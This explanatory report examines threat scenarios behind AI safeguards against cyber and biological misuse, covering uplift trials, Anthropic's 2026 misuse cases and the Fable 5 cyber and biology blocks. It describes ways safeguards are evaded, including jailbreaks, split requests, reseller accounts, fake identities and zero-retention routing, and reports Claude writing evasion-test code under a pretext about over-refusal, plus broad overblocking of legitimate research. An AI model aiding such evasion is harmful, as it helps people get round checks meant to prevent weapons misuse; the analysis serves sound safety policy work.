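# Threat scenarios behind AI safeguards against cyber and biological misuse: what they leave out and how to structure them

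## What a threat scenario contains and how it shapes a safeguard

A threat scenario describes how someone could use an AI model to cause harm. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, prepare these scenarios before release because the models are dual use. The skill that lets a network's defender find a software flaw also lets an intruder find it, and the biology behind a vaccine overlaps with the biology behind a weapon. A full scenario covers the actor, how they get access to the model, the tasks they carry out, and the harm that results. It also compares what the actor could do with and without the model. Developers use these scenarios to work out which safeguards they need. A safeguard is any measure that reduces misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, closing accounts, or restricting who may use the model.

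Threat-scenario analysis means listing the scenarios, judging how likely and how severe each one is, and deciding which ones the safeguards must stop. Most companies call it threat modelling, a term from cybersecurity and national security. Some form of it appears in most frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a company states what dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept of these frameworks.

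Much of what outsiders know about the analysis itself comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its reports give the developers' own view of their practice, but they also list many open problems.

### The parts of a scenario

Consider a burglar who wants the bicycles in a padlocked garden shed and asks an AI model for help.

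The actor is the burglar, and a useful description covers their skill, money, time and intent. This burglar has never picked a lock and has a few free evenings. Anthropic's framework at the time was about as specific for weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) records that the company assumed attackers with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

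The access path is how the burglar reaches the model. In this scenario, the burglar uses the free public app under their own name. Other paths could be the programming interface that software companies use, a reseller, a job as a contractor who tests the model, or an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The path matters because the developer's safeguards may differ between paths, and a downloaded model lacks many of them.

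The scenario next lists the tasks the attacker has to complete. The burglar has to recognise the lock from a photograph, learn its weak point, get a tool, practise, and open the lock in the dark without waking anyone. A model can help a great deal with some of these tasks and hardly at all with others. Security specialists call such a sequence a kill chain. In its February 2026 report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to look for bottlenecks in the chain, the steps that hold attackers back and where help from a model would matter most.

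The harm is the loss of the bicycles, multiplied by the number of sheds opened with the same advice. A model that teaches ten thousand beginners to open padlocks does a different kind of damage from one that helps a single professional into a bank vault. The Forum's cyber report lists the choice between these two ways of counting harm as an open question.

The last part of a threat scenario is the baseline, which is the tools, people and other models the burglar already has. For a burglar breaking into a shed, this means online videos, a locksmith's handbook and bolt cutters.

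Published advice covers these parts unevenly. The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report recommends scenarios that specify the actor, the vulnerabilities, the attack techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. This list covers the actor, tasks and harm, but omits the route to the model and the baseline, which usually enters later, when the company sets its limits. The Forum's July 2025 brief on biological safeguards describes the problem as misuse of "legitimately accessed" systems, so it assumes that the actor reaches the model through legitimate access.

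### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it, so it depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose 20 beginners in 100 can open the padlock after a week with videos and a handbook, and 26 in 100 can do it when they also have the model. The uplift is 6 percentage points, so the model passes if the developer's limit is 10 points.

A year later everyone has that model, so the developer measures its next one against 26. The second model raises the figure to 32, and the third raises it to 38. Each model adds 6 points to the previous figure, so all three pass. Measured against the original 20, however, the second model adds 12 points and the third adds 18. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep".

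A fixed baseline prevents the creep but can make a model appear responsible for improvements it did not cause. If better videos alone had raised the success rate to 32, a developer still measuring against 20 would blame its model for the increase. A developer that keeps to an old standard may also fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, perhaps without making any shed safer.

Companies have answered this question differently. In the frameworks that the Forum compared in 2025, Anthropic measured initial risk against the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI measured its biological threshold against the tools of 2021, while Meta and Microsoft included other available AI models among the resources an attacker already has. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the option to adjust their safeguards if a rival released a comparable model without similar protection. Counting other models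 is realistic. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards vary greatly by company and by type of risk, so an actor whom one model refuses could try another. But counting them also means that the worse a competitor's safeguards are, the smaller the measured uplift of a company's own model, and the weaker the argument for protecting it.

The 10-point limit in the example is also more precise than anything in those frameworks, which refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what those words mean. Where companies do attach numbers to a scenario, the figures often come from expert opinion because there is little historical data.

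### Why cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons

The Forum's 2025 risk taxonomy lists four features that make a risk suitable for a frontier framework. First, the model must add real risk beyond existing tools such as search engines. Second, the harm must be severe and large in scale. For comparison, the Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Third, there must be a credible path to that harm, even if it is unlikely. Fourth, the harm could happen too fast, or be too hard to reverse, for the developer to respond afterwards.

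Weapons and major cyberattacks fit this description, and the reason developers give most often is that models lower the barriers to them. Few people have the training to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and a model that replaces part of that training lets more people do so. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, all but Cohere's mention chemical or biological threats in some form, and ten list offensive cyber operations (Cohere's lists malware). For biology, the companies use nearly the same test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. For cyber, they added a second test of whether a model can carry out an entire attack without a human.

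Even for biology, the Frontier Model Forum treated the novice test as a trigger for further assessment, because information alone does not provide a laboratory or dangerous materials. By July 2026, it was describing two dangers separately. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* uses "lowering barriers to entry" to mean more people reaching existing capabilities, and "raising the ceiling of harm" to mean experts achieving what they previously could not.

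A critic in TIME argued that the field focuses on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states, organised groups and weapons that take quite different steps to make, such as explosives and nerve agents. This criticism is partly fair. In 2025, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had separate biological thresholds for experts or state programmes, but the companies fully agreed only on the threshold for low-skilled actors.

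### From a scenario to a judgement about risk

Once a developer has chosen a scenario, it turns the scenario into a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. Google DeepMind says in its framework that it identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. For the shed, the threshold might be that the model enables a person with no locksmith training to open a common padlock significantly more often than videos and handbooks do. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for biology and chemistry similarly concerns meaningful help, relative to the tools of 2021, that enables a "novice" to create a known threat. This threshold keeps the scenario's actor, baseline and harm but leaves out the access path.

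The developer next tests whether the model has crossed the threshold. The most direct test is a controlled trial, also called an uplift study, in which one group of beginners works with the model and another without it. Cheaper tests include question sets, practical exercises for the model alone, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model or its safeguards fail. No single result is conclusive, so the Forum recommends judging from several kinds of evidence together. Each kind can distort the picture. For instance, simulated networks for testing hacking ability may contain no defenders, which can make attacks look easier than they would be in practice.

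If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. In August 2026, the AI governance research organisation GovAI published *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, by Isabella Duan and colleagues, which surveys current practice and sorts it into five interventions at three levels. Two change the model. Developers can filter the training data, which for the shed would mean removing lock-picking manuals before the model learns from them. They can also train the model further to refuse harmful requests. Two more, monitoring and access control, apply at deployment. The fifth, at the governance level, is evaluation before release, which informs the release conditions and the design of the other four.

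Each of these safeguards can fail on its own, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025). A user can paste the filtered knowledge back into the conversation. A jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can defeat the trained refusals, and so can retraining the model on a few dozen harmful examples. Monitoring relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and flag or block certain kinds of content. A patient user can evade them by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. Access control fails when someone has false credentials, or real ones and bad intentions. Developers therefore combine these safeguards, hoping that an attacker who gets past one will be stopped by another. How well this works in practice is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*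 notes that evidence on the effectiveness of safeguards across real uses is limited and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

The developer then has to decide whether the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after these steps, is acceptable. This decision takes into account the model's measured ability, the expected strength of the safeguards and society's other defences, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Some developers have begun to set out their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. A 2026 risk report by Anthropic follows much the same sequence. Its chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons has sections on the threat model, the models' usage and capabilities, the company's mitigations and the overall assessment of risk, in that order.

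### How an omission travels

Suppose the developer wrote only the shed scenario, but the actual user is a trained locksmith who burgles jewellers. The threshold concerns beginners. The trial uses only beginners, so it doesn't measure how much the model helps a locksmith. The engineers train their classifier on beginners' questions, but the locksmith's remarks about pin tolerances in one brand of safe resemble ordinary trade talk. The red-teamers play beginners and report that they failed to get through. The final judgement is that residual risk is low, which is correct for the shed scenario. Every stage after the first worked as designed, but none would have led anyone to consider jewellers.

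The cyber frameworks had a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum observed in February 2026 that they generally did not discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use the models, although such attackers may be able to cause the most harm. The Forum partly defended this omission on the grounds that experts may gain less from the models in the short run. Microsoft's top threshold, however, did mention expert actors.

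Missing tasks have the same effect. A scenario of a person asking a chatbot for advice naturally leads to a safeguard that examines one question and one answer at a time. If the model is instead an agent that operates specialised biological software over many steps, the warning signs may lie in its tool calls, its code and the data it opens. The Frontier Model Forum therefore calls for agent monitoring that is distinct from chatbot monitoring, and for testing models together with biological tools, since the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone.

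A safeguard can still stop people its threat scenario left out. A classifier that blocks detailed instructions for defeating a safe will stop the locksmith as well as the beginner, even if its designers considered only the beginner, provided the locksmith's traffic passes through it. Developers also monitor how people use their models and revise the scenarios, which the Forum recommends doing continuously. But these revisions come after release and depend on someone noticing the misuse.

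A threat scenario can leave out any of its five parts, as the following cases from 2025 and 2026 show. One case involved a missing access path. Anthropic left contractor traffic outside its blocking classifiers for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Scenarios limited to cyber and biology also leave out other types of harm. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted, including scams, surveillance and conventional weapons development.

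## Biology safeguards built for novices, and the state-supported scientists who were found

The biology safeguards of 2025 were based mainly on one scenario, in which a person with basic technical training uses a chatbot to recreate an existing weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases that looked quite different. The users were working scientists, most with some form of state support, who had evaded the company's regional restrictions and wanted help with original research on viruses and toxins.

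### The novice scenario and its thresholds

Anthropic's 2025 framework had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and the Frontier Model Forum reproduced their wording. A model crossed CBRN-3 if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. It crossed CBRN-4 if it could substantially raise the abilities of a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts, for example by designing novel weapons.

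The company's current thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, make a similar division. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a scenario in which individuals or small groups "with limited resources" use a model to gain access to these weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons. The actors in that scenario are "moderately resourced" and may include teams backed by experts, and the damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

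The novice threshold, which the Forum calls "non-expert uplift", was the only one on which all the companies agreed.

By February 2026, Anthropic's stronger models were protected against misuse for known weapons by classifiers that checked conversations in real time, rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks, manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, and controls against theft of the model. For novel weapons, the expert scenario, the company listed only continued monitoring of its models' abilities, and possibly classifiers later. Yet it rated the risk from novel weapons as low "with substantial uncertainty" and the risk from known ones as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel weapons.

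### Trials of novices, at a computer and in a laboratory

How much a model helps a novice depends heavily on the kind of work, and the help can be large for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of biosecurity tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People who could use several leading models were 4.16 times more accurate than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores existed for four of the sets, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. This comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them, which suggests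 that the novices did not make full use of the models.

About 90% of the novice participants also reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models, despite safeguards designed with novices in mind. The participants were answering test questions, so this doesn't show that a request for help making a weapon would have succeeded.

Laboratory work gave a much weaker result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The only instruction they received was safety training and the goal of each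 task. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Of the 77 people with models, four completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%). Of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models, five did (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the study. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by 1.42, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

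The low completion rates limit what the trial can show. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The result surprised people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a companion survey in which 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome. The forecasts reported with the trial were 12% success without models and 27% with them.

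A newer trial from July 2026, led by Amazon, tested planning. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people to write attack plans, 139 of them in biology. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the unreleased model being tested.

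Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. They did find it in the radiological plans, and Amazon changed the model's training and content filters and tested again before wider release. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an old one. A model that helped greatly with only one of these tasks would not have met this high bar. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are expert guesses about what would have worked.

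The people who run such trials know that they are hard to interpret. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 of them and grouped their difficulties into nine challenges. Several of these apply directly to the biology trials:

- A trial can cover only a few of the routes to a weapon. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out the others.
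- Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so students and professionals stand in for them.
- Models change during a study. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to ChatGPT-5 in the seventh week.
- People get better at using AI, so a result from one summer may not hold a year later.

Researchers also disagree about what a trial should measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot of a laboratory protocol with volunteers, argues against designing these studies around a single statistical test. It recommends describing in detail how people's behaviour changes when they have a model. Such a description is less useful to a company that has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, but Hong and colleagues' results give the recommendation some support. Only nine of their 153 participants finished, which is too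 few to learn much from, but the step-by-step record shows where the models helped.

The larger gap is that all these trials studied novices. One of the organisers of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that the trial directly tested only one threat scenario. Trials of expert teams working on novel weapons would be considerably harder, because experts are harder to recruit, success in original research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Even the novice trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on what the user already knows, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial that excludes everyone with a biology degree can't detect how uplift varies with expertise in biology.

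### How much does tacit knowledge protect?

One explanation for the difference between the computer and the laboratory is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A trained biologist can see that a dish of cells is unhealthy, but a written description may not be enough to teach a beginner to see it. If making a weapon depends on many skills like this, a beginner with a chatbot is still far from being able to make one.

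Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, that safety assessments put too much trust in this barrier. They draw on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and on past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, to identify elements of technical success that a language model can describe in words. They report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and conclude that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

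The argument's weak point is the inference that someone with accurate instructions can succeed by following them. One successful bomb-maker is little evidence of how many others tried and failed, and making a virus is different from making explosives. Brent and McKelvey also knew enough to recognise a correct answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack this knowledge, so they miss errors and don't know what to ask next. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study had newer models than the three that Brent and McKelvey questioned, eight weeks to practise and no classifiers blocking their requests, and about one in twenty finished the core sequence.

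But the same trial supports part of Brent and McKelvey's argument. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video seems to convey some of what text does not. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and materials. That problem had little to do with tacit knowledge, and a later model may give better advice.

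However, the trial gave its participants a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, both of which a real attacker would have to obtain. The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier at some steps than many experts assumed, but that most novices still could not complete the whole sequence in 2025. The dispute hardly matters for a trained virologist, who already has the tacit knowledge and probably the laboratory as well.

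### The five cases

All five biological cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, involve professionally trained scientists. Anthropic withheld the names of their institutions and countries, and it does not assert that any of them intended harm. Anthropic is the only source for the cases, so outsiders cannot check how it interpreted them.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Its subject was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. The researchers wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade immunity. Such work can support vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.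 The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform routed their traffic through US infrastructure to get around the regional block and used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider does not store conversations. The platform's developers used Claude through grey-market resellers and fake accounts. Because blocked requests annoyed their customers, they built a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

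Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists kept reaching Claude through zero-retention services. The developers also wrote a test that sent prohibited prompts through the platform and failed if any reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

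Anthropic did not name the Claude models in this case or quantify the uplift. It observed that the chikungunya research continued and that Claude later gave editorial help with its write-ups, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. The classifier had worked as intended on the original requests, but the scientists still had other routes, other models and less alarming ways to describe their work.

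In the second case, a researcher used thousands of messages over several weeks to work on a plan to study how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. They worked in a region Anthropic does not serve and connected through a rented US server, using an anonymous email account. Anthropic described the institutional setting as credible but did not say whether a state supported it. The research was at an early stage, though the group probably had physical access to relevant virus samples.

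The scientists did all of this with two of Anthropic's weaker models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5. This is the only case in which the company explicitly estimated uplift. It described the help as "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design" and said a stronger model could have given much more. "Clerical" seems to understate help with designing a study, but the estimate is plausible because these models perform poorly on expert biology tasks.

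Anthropic counts the case as a success for its classifiers, because they kept the researcher away from its better models. But the researcher could still use Sonnet 4, which in February was the most capable of the company's models that had only the lighter protections. These included trained refusals and channels for reporting vulnerabilities, but no real-time classifier. Anthropic explained in September that it had aimed the safeguards on its older models mostly at content that might help novices recreate known weapons. Because of that focus on novices, an expert planning new experiments with bird flu could keep working.

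The third case involved a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5. A reseller's customer used it to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans. The application came from a state-associated infectious disease laboratory and concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

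The classifier did not block the application, because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. But research into which genes help a virus evade the immune system can help someone preserve or strengthen those genes as well as remove them. Anthropic gave no uplift estimate for this case. As far as its descriptions allow a comparison, a model gave more substantial scientific help here than in any of the other four cases.

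The last two cases concerned toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher, in a state-supported programme, built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the catalogue also included molecules that cause paralysis. The other researcher redesigned various toxins under a national research programme, mostly for stated therapeutic purposes. This researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and asked it to keep the identity of some toxins and proteins vague. Anthropic did not name any models or estimate uplift in either case.

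The classifier did not interfere with most of the work on either project, and Anthropic says it intended this. It had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas these users were experts working on new compounds. The company banned the accounts in May 2026 because the users had evaded its regional restrictions. It might not have objected to the same requests from a laboratory in a supported country.

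These are selected cases, and Anthropic does not present them as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The selected cases show that scientists in such programmes want the models, know how to get them and can often use them for dual-use work. Whether this makes a weapon more likely depends on how much the models speed up an expert, which the novice trials could not measure.

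### Why stated intent is a poor signal

In the novice scenario, a request often makes the user's purpose fairly clear, as when someone asks how to load a pathogen into a device for spreading it. Anthropic argues that such openness usually indicates an unsophisticated actor. An expert can break the work into ordinary scientific questions, each with a legitimate use, and never mention a weapon.

An expert working for a biological weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. If one of them had explained the purpose of their work to an AI model, the explanation would have been wrong even though the researcher believed it.

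Suspicious behaviour can also have an innocent explanation. The researcher who wanted vague progress reports may have been concealing a weapons project or following confidentiality rules that protect unpublished work. A false location doesn't prove much about purpose either, since a scientist in an unsupported country who wants to study painkillers also has to evade the block.

A classifier that examines one conversation is unlikely to tell these people apart. Anthropic concludes that other information is needed, such as who holds the account, where they work and what they have asked over time. The platform in the first case hid all three. It put many scientists behind one service, disguised their location and used an arrangement that left no stored conversations. The threat scenarios leave out both this kind of access and these scientists, and the access made the scientists harder to find.

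### Fable 5 and the cost to research

Anthropic took a much broader approach with Claude Fable 5, blocking almost all biology questions when it launched the model in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, gives the reasons. Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's assessments indicated that it could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Anthropic's threat scenario extended well beyond novices to sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and the company cited the US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain offensive chemical or biological weapons programmes.

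When the classifier flags a question as restricted biology, the system passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in the field, instead of simply refusing it. At launch, this happened even to people who wanted to understand a blood test. Anthropic had expected such false positives and accepted them because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

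Over the following weeks, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the rules defining what the classifier should catch, and retrained it. In the company's own tests, the new version cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and the company acknowledged that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

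The 85% figure is therefore little help in judging how much the safeguards hinder scientists. Someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Work like this falls within the blocked area, and Anthropic itself considers biology and medicine the field where AI could do the most good.

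A vaccine researcher whose question Fable 5 blocks can still use Opus 5, the model that drafted the orthopoxvirus application in an hour. So can a scientist in a weapons programme, if Opus 5's own safeguards let the question through. The more capable Fable 5 is than Opus 5, the more the block hinders legitimate researchers and the more protection it provides. Anthropic's description of Fable 5 suggests a considerable difference, which makes the broad block at launch look defensible as a temporary measure. It becomes harder to defend the longer professional researchers have no way round it.

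METR had recommended in its February article on the laboratory trial that developers build safeguards before they urgently need them, partly because early use gives them time to reduce false positives. Without that time, as with Fable 5, users put up with the errors while the developer fixes them.

Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2, from a model that can "significantly help" to one that can "functionally substitute". Read literally, the new wording sets a higher threshold. A model that drafts a virologist's grant application in an hour has arguably given significant help, but it hasn't replaced the virologist. A model could therefore make a state programme considerably faster and still fall below the threshold. Even with the higher threshold, Fable 5's block was broader than the old safeguards.

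Anthropic offers professional researchers trusted access, meaning fewer restrictions once it has checked their identity and work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. This suits experts better than relying on a classifier to infer their purpose. However, Anthropic must still judge institutions, and the bird flu researcher belonged to a credible one. Verification also works only if the person Anthropic checked is the one using the account. A reseller with one approved account could share it with a dozen customers, and Anthropic would struggle to notice without stored conversations.

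## The Fable 5 cyber safeguards and the Amazon report

Anthropic blocked several subjects on Claude Fable 5, including biology and cybersecurity. The model went offline three days after its release because of a dispute over the cybersecurity block. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software. The US government treated this as a threat to national security, while Anthropic called it routine defensive work that weaker models could do just as well. The two sides had different attackers and baselines in mind, and Anthropic had not yet published a detailed list of what its safeguards should stop.

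### From release to redeployment

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected companies and infrastructure operators access for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, and when its classifiers flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

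On the evening of Thursday, 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, and that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, so it had little obvious reason to want the model gone. Its spokesperson would not discuss the details.

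The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

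On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

### How the classifiers sort requests

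Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published with Fable 5, describes a two-stage cyber safeguard. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. Whether the system blocks the conversation depends on both verdicts. Anthropic trained the system on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks written by automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic also required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days, which ruled out the kind of zero-retention service that the virologists' platform had used.

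In July, after the model's return, Anthropic published a detailed account of what the classifiers should and should not catch. It has four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to test it), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
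| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Defenders also use some of the prohibited techniques, for example to test whether their own antivirus software can be fooled. Anthropic prohibits these techniques because it thinks attackers gain much more from them than defenders do. High-risk dual use is harder to judge. A penetration tester and an attacker take the same steps, and the difference is whether the network's owner gave permission. A classifier that reads the conversation can't verify permission, so Anthropic blocks both.

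The safety margin is a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 security requests come from attackers, and that the classifier blocks 9 of those 10 along with 50 of the 990 honest requests. If Anthropic made it sensitive enough to catch all 10, it might block 300 honest ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin also limits what some jailbreaks can reach. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer than it is may unlock requests in this band without unlocking anything dangerous. Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within the band.

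The rule about software flaws depends on what other models can do. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and the security community has long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers. If many models can find a flaw, stopping Fable 5 from finding it barely hinders attackers and takes a tool away from defenders. A flaw that only Fable 5 or a top human expert could find would give an attacker something new. Anthropic calls finding such flaws "high-uplift" and tries to block it. It also blocks the automatic writing of exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack.

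This aim is sensible, but it would be hard for a classifier to apply. When someone asks a model to check a file for bugs, nobody yet knows whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for years. The classifier can also process the model's answer, but judging it correctly would require knowing what every other widely available model would have found, which isn't in the conversation. A wide margin is a crude way to compensate for this missing information.

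### What Anthropic had published at launch

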